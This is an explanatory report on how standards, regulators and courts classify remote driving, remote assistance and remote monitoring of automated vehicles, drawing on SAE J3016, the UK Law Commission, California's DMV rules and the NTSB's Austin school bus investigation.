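# How laws define autonomy when a machine is driven or supervised from a distance

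## What remote operators do and which words the laws use

"Remote operator" is the general term for a person who drives, guides or watches a vehicle, aircraft or robot from somewhere else, whether at a desk with screens or nearby with a joystick. Many cars, drones and delivery robots with no driver or pilot on board depend on one. The term covers three kinds of work. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, the vehicle's own system drives, and the operator gives it information, advice or a new goal. In remote monitoring, the operator watches and steps in if needed. Licences, permits and liability for a crash can all depend on what the law calls the operator and whether it still treats the machine as autonomous.

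A vehicle with an empty driver's seat may still need help from a person elsewhere. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for remote support of low-speed driverless shuttles, lists situations in which a shuttle needs such help. At a bus bay, its sensors may not reach far enough behind it to show when it can pull out, so someone in the control centre checks extra cameras and tells it when the way is clear. At a junction, it may be unable to read the traffic light. Sudden fog may stop it, and if the cameras still show enough, a remote driver takes it to the nearest hard shoulder. ISO classes the bus bay and the traffic light as planned events, so a shuttle can need help at the same spot on every trip even when nothing has gone wrong. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote operation as a bridging technology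 for driverless services whose software cannot yet handle everything a human driver can.

Lawmakers who want to regulate this work face several conflicting vocabularies. Shi and colleagues collected examples. In robotics a "teleoperator" is the machine, while in road research it is the person. A 2024 paper before a United Nations road-traffic working party used "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assistance, but other researchers use it for all tasks other than driving, such as dispatch and talking to passengers. Sources also disagree on the number of jobs. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists three (driving, assistance and monitoring). Shi and colleagues list two, because they treat monitoring as part of the other two. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a committee draft on human remote support, covers the "remote monitor" and the "remote assistant" but not the remote driver.

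According to the Ohio Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* (2026), a research project due to finish in 2027, many US state laws on automated driving do not address remote users, and those that do require only a valid licence. No state requires companies to tell passengers when a remote driver has control. The project summary also states that no standards exist for things like latency and operator response time, which is slightly too strong. The ISO shuttle standard has covered both since June 2025, but only for vehicles with a top speed of about 32 km/h on predefined routes, which excludes ordinary robotaxis.

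### The basic concepts

The closest thing to a common vocabulary for road vehicles is *J3016* (2021), a set of definitions from the engineering standards body SAE International. ISO and SAE publish a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, and the ISO/SAE text is still in its first edition. A revision is under way, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a project under the same title that began in August 2023. J3016 is not law and imposes no requirements, and it warns that "driver" and "operator" may mean something different in a statute.

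Its central concept is the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of driving in traffic. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time, so a dispatcher who sends a car across town is not driving it. In one of SAE International's examples, a person stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, letting go if a dog runs in front of it. That person is a remote driver because watching the road is part of the task, even though the car does all the steering and braking.

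An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, at least in some conditions. Those conditions are its operational design domain, for instance a mapped city centre in dry weather, or a military base in daylight at up to 25 miles per hour. When the system fails or the vehicle leaves that domain, a person or the system must perform the fallback. A person can do this by taking over the driving, and either can do it by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

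SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human performs at least part of the dynamic driving task. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs all of it while engaged. These upper levels differ in whether a human or the system performs the fallback, and in whether the operational design domain is limited.

| Level | Who performs the fallback | Operational design domain |
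|---|---|---|
| 3 | A person, aboard or remote, who must respond when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | The system itself | Limited |
| 5 | The system itself | Any road and conditions that a typical human driver could manage |

Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, classifies Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4. The level describes the driving feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels in a day. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively, so a regulator who asks for a vehicle's level receives the manufacturer's statement of what it intended the feature to do.

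Remote operation can make it hard to tell Level 3 from Level 4. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. She said the car is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it around with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself. The text of J3016 is less clear-cut. One of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down on a campus, parks itself at the roadside and is then driven home by a remote driver. J3016 also allows temporary human operation of such vehicles when conditions fall outside the operational design domain. The delivery vehicle had made itself safe before anyone took over. A robotaxi that can wait safely behind the double-parked vehicle has arguably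 done the same, and on that reading it would remain Level 4 even if someone briefly steered it with a joystick.

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between the operator's command and the vehicle's response. ISO expresses it in metres, as the largest difference between the true distance to the fastest other road user and the distance the operator sees. If two cars approach each other at 50 km/h and the picture arrives half a second late, they are about 14 metres closer than they look. ISO therefore limits remote driving of its shuttles to 6 km/h and 60 seconds, which allows at most 100 metres of travel.

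Three more terms come from outside J3016. One-to-many operation means one remote operator is responsible for several machines at once. A human is in the loop when the machine waits for that person's decision before acting, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The same operator can go from one to the other within a minute. When a shuttle waits at the bus bay for clearance, the operator is in the loop for that decision. If the operator keeps watching after the shuttle pulls away and can stop it, the operator is on the loop.

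### Four operations

Four invented but ordinary operations raise most of the problems of classification.

- (a) The remotely driven car. A person at a desk with a wheel, pedals and screens drives an empty car from the depot to a customer's door. Shi and colleagues call this continuous remote driving: the whole trip happens under remote control, and the car has no automated driving system active or available.
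- (b) The robotaxi that asks for advice. It drives itself within a mapped city. When it stops for an object in its lane, a remote operator looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.
- (c) The watched drone fleet. Twenty drones fly planned routes on their own while one person follows them on a map and can order any of them to land.
- (d) The alternating pavement robot. It finds its own way along the pavement, but at awkward crossings a person steers it with a joystick and then hands control back.

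J3016 fits the first two best because SAE International wrote it for motor vehicles on public roads. Some of its terms are useful for describing the pavement robot, but it does not govern that machine. Aviation has its own vocabulary.

### Four tests that a definition can use

Words such as "autonomous", "driverless" and "unmanned" involve four different questions, though they sound interchangeable. A legal definition may use one of these questions or combine several.

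Some definitions depend on where the human is. One example is "unmanned", a term SAE International advises against because it does not distinguish a remotely driven vehicle from one that drives itself. SAE International counts someone on the back seat of the moving car as a remote driver, as long as that person cannot reach the ordinary controls, whereas the British standards body, BSI (2023), requires the remote driver to be beyond line of sight.

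A definition can instead be based on the system's capabilities. To count as an "automated driving system", the hardware and software must be able to perform the whole driving task, regardless of who is currently performing it. A Level 4 feature in a test car therefore remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The classification stays the same throughout a trip, which is convenient for anyone who has to approve a vehicle in advance, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer's account of what the system can do.

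The definition may instead depend on what the system is doing at the time. SAE International distinguishes a vehicle "equipped" with an automated driving system from one that such a system is operating, and states that "Remote driving is not driving automation." Under this approach, a vehicle's status can change during a trip. The pavement robot is automated on the straight and remotely driven at the crossing, so a reliable log is needed to establish which it was at the moment of a collision.

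Finally, a definition can depend on whether a human is able to intervene. Read literally, this test would exclude almost every machine, since even a remote stop button would make a robotaxi less than autonomous. A narrower test is whether safety depends on the intervention. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland adopted this test in 2022. Under their condition, which BSI (2023) records in its entry on self-driving, the vehicle must drive safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring it. BSI changed its definition of remote driving in a similar way. The 2022 definition followed SAE International and covered real-time performance of the dynamic driving task. Since 2023 the definition has expressly included monitoring the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention, so a person can count as driving without having touched a control.

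The answers can differ widely for operation (a), the remotely driven car. A useful comparison is a variant in which the car does have a Level 4 system, but the company leaves it switched off and has a person drive the whole way.

| Test | Car with no automated driving system | Car with a Level 4 system switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the human? | Nobody is aboard, so the car is unmanned | Nobody is aboard, so the car is unmanned |
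| What is the system capable of? | There is no such system, so the car is not automated | It could drive the trip alone, so the car is automated |
| What is the system doing now? | Nothing: a person is driving | Nothing: a person is driving |
| Can a human intervene? | Yes, and the trip depends on it | Yes, and this trip depends on it |

The capability test classifies the two cars differently, even though they look identical from the pavement and have the same person at the same desk. J3016's definition of "driverless operation" produces an odd result for the second car. The term means the on-road operation of an unoccupied vehicle equipped with an automated driving system, which, read literally, includes a car that a human drives remotely the whole way. An automatic emergency stop on loss of the radio link would not make the first car automated, because SAE International does not count a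 momentary intervention as driving automation.

No single test suits every purpose. An authority that approves vehicles has to look at what the system can do, because it decides before any trip takes place. A court deciding who was driving at the moment of a crash has to look at what the system was doing. An answer reached for one purpose may be wrong for the other. A statute that covers vehicles with nobody aboard could put a remotely driven car under a robotaxi permit, even though it has no driving software to inspect. A statute based on what the system is currently doing would treat it as an ordinary car whose driver sits elsewhere.

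### The order of work

Classification goes best in a fixed order, since each step needs the answer to the one before it.

1. Describe the human's task without using any legal label. Record what the operator sees, what the operator's command does inside the machine, and what happens if the operator does nothing. The line between advice and driving is in dispute, and a plain description will survive whichever way a court or regulator draws it.
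2. Find the definition that applies to this kind of machine in this place, and work out which of the four tests it contains.
3. Name the responsible person. It may be the operator at the desk, but a law can also place the duty on a company or on somebody who never sees the vehicle.
4. Count the machines for which that person is responsible at the same moment, and look for a legal limit on the number. Where the law gives no number, a duty of constant attention may set one in practice.
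5. Check any separate rule that requires human oversight of the AI system. This comes last because it depends on the count: an operator with a stop button and one drone to watch may be able to use it in time, and the same operator with twenty drones may not.

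## Deciding whether a remote operator drives, advises or watches

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff can make a vehicle do. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The replies show that job titles are an unreliable way to classify remote staff. Tesla calls its robotaxi staff "remote assistance operators", yet they can take direct control of a car. Motional wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but its "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents approve plans and suggest paths, which other companies call remote assistance.

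It is safer to ignore the title and go through the person's commands one at a time, with the same questions for each.

1. What can the person send? The list should include commands that staff hardly ever use, and any duty to watch without sending anything. A good starting point is the set of situations that the automated system cannot handle alone, which *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* recommends as the basis for choosing between the two kinds of support.
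2. Can the vehicle refuse the command? A vehicle refuses when its software compares the command with what its own sensors detect, and then delays, changes or drops it. It is important to find out what the software compares. A check for obstacles in the path will not catch a wrong answer about the meaning of a sign.
3. What happens if the person is late, and what happens if the person is wrong? These need separate answers. A car that can wait safely for an hour may still do something dangerous as soon as it receives a bad answer.

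| What the answers show | Category |
|---|---|
| The vehicle carries out the person's steering, braking or acceleration | Remote driving |
| The vehicle is safe only while the person watches and steps in without a request | Remote driving on the British definition below, even if the job title is "monitor" |
| The person answers or suggests; the vehicle works out its own path and stays safe if no answer comes | Remote assistance |
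| The person watches for another reason, such as planning routes or looking after passengers | Remote monitoring |

The category applies to each command rather than to the person who gives it. Answering the last question can also reveal a kind of advice that the table doesn't cover, where waiting for the advice is safe but getting it wrong is dangerous. Most of the current dispute is about this kind of advice.

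### Where advice turns into control

The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the UK government from the law reform body for England and Wales, is the most careful attempt to establish when a remote operator is driving. It defines a driver as an individual who does any one of three things: steers; brakes, releases a brake or accelerates; or monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI took its current definition of remote driving from this advice.

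English courts already set a low threshold for what counts as driving. In one case the Commission cites, a drunk man sat in the driving seat and released the parking brake, and the car rolled 30 feet. The steering was locked and there was no key in the ignition, but the court still convicted him of driving under the influence. In 2018 a man pleaded guilty to dangerous driving after he set a driver assistance system to 40 mph on a motorway and moved to the passenger seat. The Commission agrees with this approach. If someone who does only part of the driving were not a driver, a vehicle that cannot drive itself could be on the road with nobody legally driving it.

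The Commission changed the part about monitoring after an objection from Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software. It had first proposed to count only people who watch in order to use the vehicle's controls. Oxbotica described a system in which the operator flags obstacles that the sensors have missed but has no access to the steering or brakes. That vehicle could not count as self-driving, because it is unsafe without the operator. It would have no driver either, so the Commission's earlier recommendations would have banned it. The Commission therefore widened the definition to cover any input that makes the vehicle change speed or direction. A person with only a stop button can now be a driver, but someone who watches the same screen is not driving if the vehicle is safe without their monitoring.

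J3016 is less clear about the person who only flags hazards. Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out to Yoshida in an interview for *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that J3016 has no separate term for a remote monitor. The standard counts monitoring the road as part of the dynamic driving task, but it defines a remote driver as someone "able to operate the vehicle", and Oxbotica's operator is not. On Gallun's reading, someone who passively watches a feed and waits for alerts has no driving role until they start to drive or assist. The Commission would probably agree about that person.

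The Commission found the line between steering and advising harder to draw. It started from the view that an advised vehicle considers the input but chooses a safe path itself. The consultancy TRL replied that this depends on the manoeuvre. If a vehicle's minimal risk manoeuvre is simply an emergency stop, "advising" it to perform one looks very much like braking. Motional, for example, lets its agents direct a car to stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. Oxbotica went further and argued that even a person in the driving seat is only advising a modern car, because electronics sit between the pedal and the brakes and automatic emergency braking can act without any command. The Commission accepted that the distinction can be unclear and called it "a matter of fact and degree" for a court.

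Oxbotica's argument goes too far, since it would mean that nobody is ever a driver, but it does show that having software between the person and the wheels doesn't determine whether that person is driving. It is more useful to ask whether the person or the automated system has to brake if a child runs out while the vehicle is carrying out the command. The person is advising if the system brakes as part of its ordinary driving, and driving if they have to brake themselves, with automatic braking as a backup. By the same reasoning, the car owner with the key fob in J3016 is a remote driver.

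The Commission also wanted less to depend on the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. One licensed company would be responsible for both, and a victim's compensation would not depend on proving who or what was in charge. The distinction would still matter in criminal law, because a driver can commit many offences, from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving, while a negligent assistant can commit only a few, such as gross negligence manslaughter in very serious cases.

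### Whether advice can be safety-critical

In the United States the argument is mainly about whether a remote assistant's work affects safety at all, and less about who is driving. The industry bases its position on guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies that develop automated vehicles. AVSC-I-04-2023 describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC, 2023). A disputed sentence adds that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT", meaning the dynamic driving task.

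AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example from the AVSC's director, Darcyne Foldenauer. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead traffic onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The car sends its camera and sensor data to a remote assistant, who confirms that it may follow the lines. The car then drives itself around the site. The assistant's role does not include noticing dangers and intervening.

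The companies support this position with claims about how their vehicles behave. Interiano wrote that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who do not continuously monitor any car and whose advice the driving system can use or reject. In its letter to Markey, Waymo added that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, and that the system resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. It also pointed to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it follows the consortium's guidance.

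The main challenge to the choice between "driver" and "assistant" comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, and the journalist Junko Yoshida. In 2026 they proposed replacing it with six roles. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* gives each role an on-site and a remote version. The last column of the table below matches the roles to this report's categories.

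| Role | What the person does | Remote example | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one aspect of the vehicle's motion | Steers from a data centre | Remote driving |
| Supervisor | Watches all the time and intervenes without a request | Holds an emergency stop button | Remote driving on the Law Commission's definition |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Tells the car whether a light is red | Remote assistance |
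| Responder | Deals with an incident that has no set answer | Works out how to free a stuck car | Remote assistance, or remote driving if the person takes the controls |
| Standby | Stays alert enough to take up another role in time | Waits in a call-centre pool | None until a request arrives |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses and repairs | Decides whether a warning light should end the trip | None |

In practice, a remote operator's work doesn't always fit one of these categories. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. This is a responder's job, and the 911 call in particular is hard to describe as advice to the car's computer.

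Koopman focuses mainly on who makes the decision. A system asks for help when it is not sure enough to act alone, and asking would be pointless if no reply could change its behaviour. If its behaviour does depend on the reply, the person who replies has affected safety and owes due care over that one decision. Koopman adds that identifying an object or reading a traffic light is part of the dynamic driving task, though far from all of it. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a case from January 2024, when a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

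The industry has a good reply to the point about the driving task, because SAE International uses the empty bag from operation (b) as an example of remote assistance. Recognising objects is part of the driving task, yet SAE International does not call the person who identifies the bag a driver. UN negotiators have considered similar language, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to describe remote intervention as support for "tactical functions" while the automated system still performs the entire driving task. Ordinary law also distinguishes advisers from drivers. The Law Commission notes that a driving instructor who only gives advice is not driving, and neither is a banksman, the marshal who directs a reversing lorry.

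But the banksman is advising a human driver who, unlike an automated system, can be prosecuted or sued for following bad directions. Koopman objects that a computer is not a legal person and has no established duty of care to other road users. Calling the computer "responsible" may therefore mean that no one can be held legally responsible.

When AutoVision News covered the guidance, Koopman called it "useful and timely" and explained that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he now strongly disagrees with any notion that assistants have no role in safety. The two positions are closer than they look, because he has long preferred a rule that holds the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving by its system, including when the system accepts bad advice, and he warns against making low-paid staff take the blame.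 But he rejects the inference that an assistant's mistakes cannot hurt anyone because the company's system is in charge.

I think that is the right place to object, because the companies' evidence is mostly about what happens when no answer comes. It is fairly persuasive on that, but it covers wrong answers much less. BSI's definition avoids the problem by excluding immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance while listing safety among the things that assistance supports. France's transport ministry offers a practical rule in DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), which requires the safety demonstration to include the operator's part if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely. This makes a company account for the assistant's errors without requiring the assistant to be called a driver.

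Some failures fall outside any classification of the remote operator. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, also asks what happens if a vehicle fails to seek help, or cannot stay safe while it waits. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco failed to seek help in this sense. It sent a crash alert to its operations centre, but pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath before waiting for a reply.

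### Refusal of bad advice and the Austin school bus

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, reports that all seven companies gave assurances that their automated systems would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the published letters clearly support this. May Mobility, for example, wrote that its system must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Tesla's letter instead describes a "safety envelope" that limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command. Those limits make a bad command less dangerous, but they do not detect that it is bad.

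The best-documented failure is case HWY26FH007, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

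Under the procedure above, this was remote assistance, because the car did its own driving and the agent sent a one-word answer with no duty to watch the road. If the agent had answered late, the car would have kept waiting, which was safe. The wrong answer led the car to break the law beside a bus that was loading children. The agent would not be a driver under the Law Commission's definition, but fits Koopman's description of a decider.

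The NTSB has not explained why the car did not refuse, but the prompt suggests a reason. Waymo's example of refusal involves a cyclist, whom the car can detect whatever the agent has told it. In Austin, the car was asking the agent about the very fact that made it illegal to proceed. Once it had accepted the answer, an obstacle check would have found a clear lane. Refusal is therefore likely to work best when advice conflicts with something the car can sense for itself, and worst when the advice answers a question the car could not settle alone. Anyone who relies on a company's promise of refusal should ask for tests in which the agent gives wrong answers to such questions.

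Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. A delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove on, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene.

The NTSB released its account on 3 March 2026 and still marked it as preliminary in September. It has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* that the board has looked into another Austin case, from 25 March.

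One agent's mistake cannot explain the whole series of incidents. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to change the software that let cars pass school buses. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether that fix had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

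### Low-speed control at Tesla and Waymo

Of the commands Tesla lists, changing the destination and unlocking a door fall outside the dynamic driving task. A "nudge", which moves the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, could be advice if the automated system watches the road and can stop. The last resort is remote driving: when everything else has failed, Tesla allows an operator to take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. (Elsewhere in the same letter, it says that direct input can start only when the car is stationary.) Tesla stresses that this is rare and brief, and that it saves waiting for someone to come and move the car. Those are reasons to allow it, but it is still remote driving, since under the Law Commission's approach even releasing a brake can count as driving.

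Waymo's tool is harder to classify. It is meant for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road without getting fully onto the shoulder. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance "at fixed steering angles". As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, and the company maintains that it has never used remote driving.

EU law has a category that might fit. According to the Law Commission, the 2022 regulation on automated driving systems lets a remote operator request that a stationary vehicle that has performed a minimal risk manoeuvre move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator is not driving, because the automated system continues to perform the driving task. Waymo's 2 mph (about 3 km/h) is below that limit, but low speed alone does not bring the tool within this category. That would depend on who chooses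 the steering angle and whether the car's own system detects people and stops for them as it moves. If the agent picks the angle and the car only carries it out, the agent is steering, even at low speed.

Zoox's staff monitor its fleet, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help and never have to respond in real time to avoid a collision. If that is right, they are not driving under the Law Commission's definition. The staff instructions would be better evidence of this than the letter. The same job would count as driving if the instructions told staff to press stop on seeing a hazard and the system depended on someone doing so.

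### Why delay matters more for driving

Markey also asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. The figures below come from Markey's office and the companies' letters.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad (medians) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
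| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

These numbers are hard to compare because some are medians, others are ranges, and only Motional separated the two directions. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a corresponding limit for remote assistance.

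A remote driver constantly makes small corrections, each based on a picture that is already out of date, and each command then takes time to reach the car. With Motional's figures, these two delays total 380 milliseconds, excluding the driver's reaction time. (Motional does not allow remote driving, so this is only an illustration.) A car travels about five metres in that time at 30 mph. A low speed limit partly compensates for the delay, because the car would travel only about 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 34 centimetres at 2 mph.

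Advice usually involves a single exchange while the car is stationary or driving itself. Waymo says this takes seconds, including the time the agent needs to look and reply, so an extra tenth of a second of delay when the agent is in the Philippines adds little. The car can also check the scene again before it acts, and Zoox says its robotaxi would not follow outdated guidance that conflicted with current conditions.

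This holds only for changes that the car can detect by itself. Suppose glare has blinded the car's camera, so it queries the agent about whether a light is green. The agent correctly answers yes, but the light turns red two seconds later, and the car may not be able to see that either. For a question like this, the useful figure is the total time from the picture to the manoeuvre, which can be too long even when the company has an excellent network. The companies' fallback of pulling over when the connection fails has a similar limit because, as Markey's office points out, it assumes that the car can reach a safe place without help.

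Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that told Markey its staff can take direct control of a car, gave no latency figure. It said only that the car checks the quality of the connection before accepting a command.

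## Finding the legal driver of a car or truck in the United States

In the United States, state law mostly decides who counts as a vehicle's driver. California is the best state to examine in detail because its rules define remote driving and remote assistance separately and assign different duties to each. Someone who steers or brakes a car remotely is a driver and needs a state permit, while someone who gives a robotaxi remote guidance is not a driver. When the automated system is driving, the car has no legal driver. If the car breaks a traffic law during that time, the police can send a notice to the manufacturer.

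### From the driver's seat to the driving task

California's early drafts defined autonomy by whether someone in the driver's seat was controlling the vehicle. *Express Terms* (2016), a draft from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defined "autonomous mode" as operation "without active physical control by a natural person sitting in the vehicle's driver's seat". Read literally, this included a car that someone was driving from a desk, since nobody in the driver's seat was controlling it. But the next sentence required the autonomous technology to be engaged, which suggested that such a car was excluded.

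The California DMV removed this conflict before it adopted its first driverless rules in 2018. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it deleted the reference to the driver's seat and replaced a phrase about monitoring the road with one about supervising the technology's performance of the dynamic driving task. The rules then depended on what the technology was doing, regardless of where the person sat.

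The current rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, keep that approach in simpler words. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines autonomous mode as the status of a vehicle "when the automated driving system is performing the dynamic driving task". California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the definition should make clear whether the system is engaged, particularly when a first responder has to deal with the car. A driverless test car must also have an indicator in the cabin that shows this. (Drafts of the rules run deleted and new wording together, so it is safer to quote the adopted order.)

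The term "autonomous vehicle" depends on capability instead. The vehicle must have an automated driving system and be able to operate within its design domain without a person controlling or monitoring the driving, so it remains an autonomous vehicle while a person drives it. The DMV also does not have to accept the manufacturer's word about the level of automation, whereas a regulator following J3016 would. It can rely on demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the permit system by describing its product as driver assistance.

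One definition, "conventional mode", still depends on where the driver sits. It applies when a driver physically located in the driver's seat controls the vehicle with the automated system disengaged. A remotely driven car therefore has no mode under these definitions. It is not in conventional mode because its driver is not in the driver's seat, and it is not in autonomous mode because a person is driving it. The person driving remotely still counts as its "driver", because that term covers anyone who drives or physically controls the vehicle outside autonomous mode, wherever they sit.

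| Situation | Autonomous vehicle? | Mode | Title of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drives itself and asks a person for advice | Yes | Autonomous | Remote assistant; there is no driver |
| A person at a desk drives a Level 4 car whose system is off | Yes | Neither | Remote driver, who is also the driver |
| A person in the driver's seat drives the same car | Yes | Conventional | Driver |
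| A person at a desk drives a car with no automated system | No | None | Outside these rules; ordinary traffic law applies |

The cars in the second and fourth rows are the two that looked identical from the pavement in the comparison of the four tests. California's autonomous vehicle rules cover the car in the second row but not the one in the fourth.

The case is harder when a person brakes remotely while the system continues to steer. That person is a remote driver, because the definition of "remote driver" covers someone who performs only part of the driving task. It is less clear whether the car is still in autonomous mode. The better reading is that it is not, because the rules define the dynamic driving task as all of the real-time functions together, and the system no longer performs all of them.

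### How one remote operator became two

The 2016 draft had a single "remote operator", the person outside the vehicle who engaged its technology. This matched the state's Vehicle Code, which since 2012 has defined the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who causes the technology to engage. A person outside the vehicle could therefore be its operator just by starting the system, without watching the road.

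By 2018 the remote operator's role had grown. The California Code of Regulations (2018) defined a remote operator as someone who holds the right class of licence, engages and monitors the vehicle, and can talk to its occupants. A remote operator "may also" be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a minimal risk condition. The term therefore covered both people who could drive the vehicle remotely and people who could only engage it, monitor it and talk to its occupants. The DMV had also dropped a plan to make remote operators complete the full training course for test drivers, and required only enough training for them to do their job safely.

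California's 2026 rules define two remote roles. A "remote driver" performs some or all of the driving task, or of the fallback, in real time, including braking, steering, accelerating and shifting gear. A "remote assistant" can give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, or give it new goals or tasks, but does not drive. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department rewrote both definitions to match J3016 after the industry complained that the draft versions did not.

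The definition of remote driving has no minimum speed, distance or duration. If a Tesla operator took direct control of a stuck robotaxi in California, the operator would need to qualify as a remote driver, even if this happened rarely.

A person who watches the road and warns the vehicle about hazards could fit California's definition of either a remote driver or a remote assistant. The state's dynamic driving task includes monitoring the driving environment, so someone who does this in real time arguably performs part of the task and is a remote driver. But a remote assistant's listed functions include alerting the system that it should fall back. The British Law Commission would treat this person as a driver if the vehicle depended on the warnings for its immediate safety, a test the California text does not use. A company could argue that the person is an assistant, but a driverless permit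 would be difficult to justify because the vehicle must be able to operate without anyone monitoring it.

The rules also create a record that can help distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. When a driverless test car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue, the manufacturer must report how it was moved. The options include "driven by the remote driver" and "moved by command issued by the remote assistant". A company that says it never drives remotely must therefore choose a category for each recovery, and the DMV can compare its answers with the controls shown in its permit application, which must include photographs.

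### What each role requires

Section 227.38 of the regulations covers remote drivers and section 227.40 covers remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Remote Driver Permit | None |
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Any valid driving licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years | No requirement |
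| Training | Certified for each type of driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Power to stop the vehicle | Required | Required |
| Fatigue | Company describes how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |
| Limit on working hours | Heavy trucks only | None |
| Drug and alcohol testing programme | Heavy trucks only | None |

These duties are stricter than those the Ohio Department of Transportation found when it summarised US state laws, where the laws covering remote users generally require only a valid licence. Both sections belong to the article on testing. The definitions also apply to commercial deployment, but the duties of a company that charges passengers are in the separate deployment article.

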